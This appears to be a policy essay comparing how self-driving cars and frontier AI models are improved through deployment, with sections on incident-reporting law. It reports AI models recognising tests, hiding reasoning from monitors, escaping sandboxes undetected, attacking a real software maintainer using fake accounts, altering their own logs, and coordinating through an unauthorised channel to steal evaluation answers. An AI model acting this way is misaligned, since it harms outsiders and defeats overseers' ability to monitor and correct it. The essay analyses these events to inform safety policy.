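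California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Incident reports submitted under the law are exempt from the state's public records law. The exemption may encourage developers to be candid, and it withholds details of model thefts that could help someone commit another. But it also means outsiders will not be able to use the reports to study AI incidents as they have studied Tesla's crashes. Members of the public can also submit reports, which could prove valuable if they are as observant as the drivers who wrote to NHTSA.

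The EU's code is voluntary, but the AI Act separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The code calls for more follow-up than the other two, with updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. It also covers a wider range of harm than SB 53, including serious damage to one person's health.

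Even if they had been in force, neither California's AI rules nor the EU code would clearly have required OpenAI to report the GPT-4o update. A model that flatters people is not a catastrophic risk as California defines it, and it becomes a serious incident under the EU code only if the company learns that it contributed to serious harm. A developer could therefore withdraw a faulty model from hundreds of millions of people without telling any regulator why.

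Cruise's omissions showed that reports need better checking. Even prompt, honest and well-checked reports would leave a gap, though, because none of the three schemes routinely collects data on how much a product is used. IIHS criticised the federal crash data for the same reason. In its July letter, NHTSA required Tesla to give its monthly mileage since July 2024 for each way of driving the car. If the agency collected the same figure from every manufacturer and published it with the software versions, outsiders could begin to check whether crashes become less common from one release to the next.

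## How far the comparison with cars holds for frontier AI models

Much of the evidence about learning from customers comes from driving software, because companies and regulators can count miles and crashes. AI companies make the comparison too. When OpenAI defended iterative deployment in 2025, it said it borrows the idea of layered defences from autonomous vehicles, aerospace and nuclear power. Under this approach, an accident can happen only if several safeguards all fail.

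| Feature | Driving software | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Human drivers' crashes per mile | None for most uses |
| What counts as a failure | Usually a collision or a broken traffic rule | Depends on who is asking and why |
| Who supervises | The driver, or the company's remote staff | The user, the developer and, increasingly, other AI models |
| Size of a single harm | Usually a few people at most | From one bad answer to an attack on many organisations |
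| Failures that strike many users at once | Possible, because cars share software | Possible, and users can also spread them by copying one another |
| Deliberate misuse | Uncommon | Constant |
| Undoing a release | The maker can update or stop its cars | The developer can switch off a model it hosts, but not one that people have downloaded |

### Where the two are alike

Carmakers and AI developers both replace their software often, so part of any good record comes from versions no longer in use. Both rely on customers to encounter situations their staff would not think of. Both also expose people who aren't customers to some of the risk, such as pedestrians near a Tesla or women whose photographs a stranger gave to Grok.

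Carmakers and AI developers also largely judge for themselves whether their products are ready. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many frontier models before release, but it needs developers to submit them. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released the model without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Mythos 5.1 did well when AISI later tested it for one kind of dangerous behaviour, so testing before release may not have revealed much, but customers could not have known that at the time.

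AI developers face a further problem when they evaluate their own models, because the models help to build the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each used a new model to debug the systems that would evaluate it. A model with hidden aims could sabotage those systems.

### Where they differ

Waymo can compare its injury rate with that of people driving in the same cities. Nobody knows how often friends, search engines or doctors would give harmful advice over a billion conversations, so an AI developer can usually show only that a new model does better than the last one. RAND's case for releasing self-driving cars early depends on comparing them with human drivers. Without a similar baseline, an AI developer can't say that its model is already 10% safer than the alternative, or that waiting would lead to more deaths.

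People broadly agree that a car collision is bad, but whether an AI model's answer is bad can depend on who asked. An explanation of how a poison works may be a good answer for a nurse and a terrible one for a murderer, even if both typed the same words. An AI company's failure rate therefore depends a good deal on how the company defines failure.

In both industries, a fault can reach many people at once, as Waymo's school-bus error did when one update spread through its fleet. But that error could cause a failure only when a car met a school bus, while anyone can copy a jailbreak the day it is published. Attackers also change their methods when a defence works, whereas next year's traffic will probably be much like this year's. Past failure rates are therefore a better guide to future ones for cars than for AI models.

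AI can compare well with cars on only one feature, the withdrawal of a product. Anthropic cut off everyone's access to Fable within days of its release, while Waymo needed nearly two weeks to update its cars for the school-bus fault. Mowshowitz thinks a company can responsibly be far more aggressive with a model it hosts than with one whose files it gives away, because it has better options if something goes wrong. But switching off a hosted model does not recover data already stolen with it.

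### Models that suspect a test

A car does not behave better because it detects a test. If a robotaxi brakes for a dummy on a closed track, engineers may doubt that the dummy looks enough like a child, but they don't have to wonder whether the software braked only because it recognised the test. The nearest exception is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. People had deliberately programmed the software to do this, and researchers exposed it by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads.

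Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to. On 2 December 2026 AISI published findings on frontier models. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI had found in its own tests that agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

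A model can consider that it is in a test without changing how it acts. Anthropic has tried to measure whether this awareness affects behavior by examining what happens inside the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 32% of Opus 5's, this internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

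In the worst case, a model's awareness that it is being tested makes most of the test useless. By the rule of three, 1,000 runs without misbehaviour put an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the model suspects a test in 960 of those runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 are evidence of how it acts when it doesn't, and the limit for that behaviour rises to 7.5%. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, but its developer would need to rule it out before relying on the 0.3% figure.

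### The weakening of visible reasoning

Developers have had a partial answer to this problem, because current models usually write out their reasoning as they work. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that companies typically use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written plans. If a model wrote that it would behave only because it was being tested, the monitor could flag it.

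AISI found that this safeguard is getting weaker. It tested how difficult a mathematics problem models could solve without writing out their working. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular thoughts when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

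In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six overall. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

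Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI had warned in May that oversight could erode. It still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

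Evidence from real use is also weaker, because a company can count only the failures it notices. If its monitors flag half as many incidents after an update, the new model may be safer, or it may be doing more of its reasoning where the monitors can't see it. The records themselves may be less reliable than a car's. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to alter the logs of their own work. But their reasoning in those cases remained readable, and the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

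### A test that reached real people

A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations.

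In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the episode with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real outsider. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued attacking in every run. When they also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three runs out of 25.

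The model gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 12% it cited the date being in 2026, though that was the real year. All the clearly invalid reasons favoured continuing the task, and Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its work.

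The problem that affects tests therefore also occurs in real use. In 0.76% of its internal traffic, OpenAI has found signs that its models thought they were in a simulation. The share is small, but a model that wrongly decides its surroundings are fake may do things it would otherwise refuse. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may not catch this. Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed a similar incident at the company, because the model had explained its actions as harmless.

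### Wentworth's argument

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the more general worry in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it, which works only if they notice the failures and survive them. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if this method works for AI. If AI does kill everyone, it will most likely be because the method broke down, so researchers who want to prevent that should study how this could happen.

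Iterative deployment could fail in two familiar ways. AI could become much more capable so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right the first time, or a model could behave well in order to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks the case for more mundane failures is more robust. If a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, they can make the program fail silently, and customers will have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback works similarly, because it corrects the faults people notice and favours the ones they overlook. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 was a mild example, although users noticed it within days.

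Developers may also not know what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and never thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. The generator passes every test of whether it produces power, but those tests don't check for that danger. Other harms take too long to show up in testing. Leaded petrol made engines run better, but a test would have needed decades of widespread use to reveal the harm to people's minds.

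Workers who made the lead additive for petrol died of lead poisoning in 1924, and scientists warned against selling it. Companies sold it for decades anyway. The petrol example is therefore partly a case of people failing to act on a warning they already had, and more field data might not have changed that.

Wentworth's argument is also conditional. Wentworth identifies the circumstances in which catastrophe is most likely, but doesn't estimate how likely those circumstances are. Someone could accept the argument and still think most AI failures will be visible and survivable, as nearly all have been so far.

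### Whether small failures resemble large ones

The first AI system capable of causing a catastrophe may have to work the first time. But if AI progress is continuous, as OpenAI assumes, smaller failures of the same kind could appear in earlier systems, and developers could learn from those. For example, a model that would cheat when lives depended on it has probably already cheated on something trivial.

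The events of 2026 partly support this. Järviniemi and colleagues describe how AISI turned its July incident into a test of 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a chance to attack an outsider. By late September AISI had run the test on GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

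| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
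| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |

Opus 4.8's occasional attacks resembled Mythos 5's frequent ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's resembled Astra's. But GPT-5.5 had a perfect score, mostly because it saw practical obstacles and not because it thought an attack was wrong. There was a warning of what a more capable successor might do in GPT-5.5's reasoning but not in its attack rate, and AISI expects reasoning to become less dependable as evidence.

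Astra's result warrants some caution. In 89% of runs, the model correctly stated that its tool responses were fabricated, so it might have acted differently on a real network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports that the institute had turned off the classifiers meant to block such attacks.

Anthropic's later models may show trial and error working, since their rate fell from 60% to almost nothing, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. The later models suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that AISI was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A carmaker that repairs a braking fault can repeat the crash test and trust the result. Anthropic may have fixed the fault just as well, but repeating the same test can no longer establish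 that.

OpenAI's premise therefore seems more reliable for finding problems than for confirming fixes, and it weakens as models approach the point where a failure could be irreversible. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a response to Wentworth, considers whether developers could start with a fairly powerful model that mostly accepts correction and carefully iterate until it always does. The response takes this possibility seriously but still argues that trying to build a superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail.

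### When the first release does the damage

Some abilities are dangerous as soon as enough people have them. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no planted weaknesses, whose design had passed a security review. Both models broke in when tested with their safeguards off.

AISI could establish this without any customers, but it could not establish how many attackers would get past the safeguards once the public had access. The developer learns that only as attackers try. An average failure rate offers little reassurance. If 10 million people can use a model, and one in a million has both the wish and the skill to misuse it for hacking, the developer faces ten attackers on the first day, and each can keep trying.

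A robotaxi company can start with a few hundred riders because its first serious crash will probably affect only one street. With a model that finds software flaws, it makes more sense to limit who gets access first than to limit how many people do. Anthropic did this when it restricted Mythos to organisations that could repair the flaws it found. Driving has no real equivalent to this head start for defenders, though it helps only those who install the repairs.

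### Harm from inside the laboratory

A model that is kept from customers can still affect other people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines OpenAI agents that spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The agents used a shared message board, which OpenAI had not authorised, to coordinate the attack.

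*The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, trying to cheat on an evaluation by stealing the answers. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, which was the warning Wentworth would want, but the company missed that and other chances to understand what was happening.

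Cars are easier to contain than AI models. A test car that fails on a closed track hits a barrier, and Uber put pedestrians at risk only when it drove its cars on public streets. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be similarly confined, but they found a way out. AISI's exercise had no such barrier, because the institute gave the models the internet access that a real attacker would have.

Doing more testing before release, rather than learning from customers, therefore carries risks too. The people at Hugging Face had not agreed to OpenAI's evaluation, just as cyclists do not agree to a public beta of driving software. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October.

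Later that month, AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Both incidents happened during evaluations, so a rule that applies only to customers' use of a model would have covered neither. A staged rollout should probably count the staff's first use of a model as its first stage. Every evaluation, before or after release, should come with limits on what the model can reach and a duty to report harm to outsiders.

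Such a duty would matter more for AI than for cars, because the victims are less able to report the harm. Someone hit by a robotaxi can usually see whose it is, but a programmer who receives malicious code from a fake account may not know that an AI model sent it, or which laboratory was running the model.
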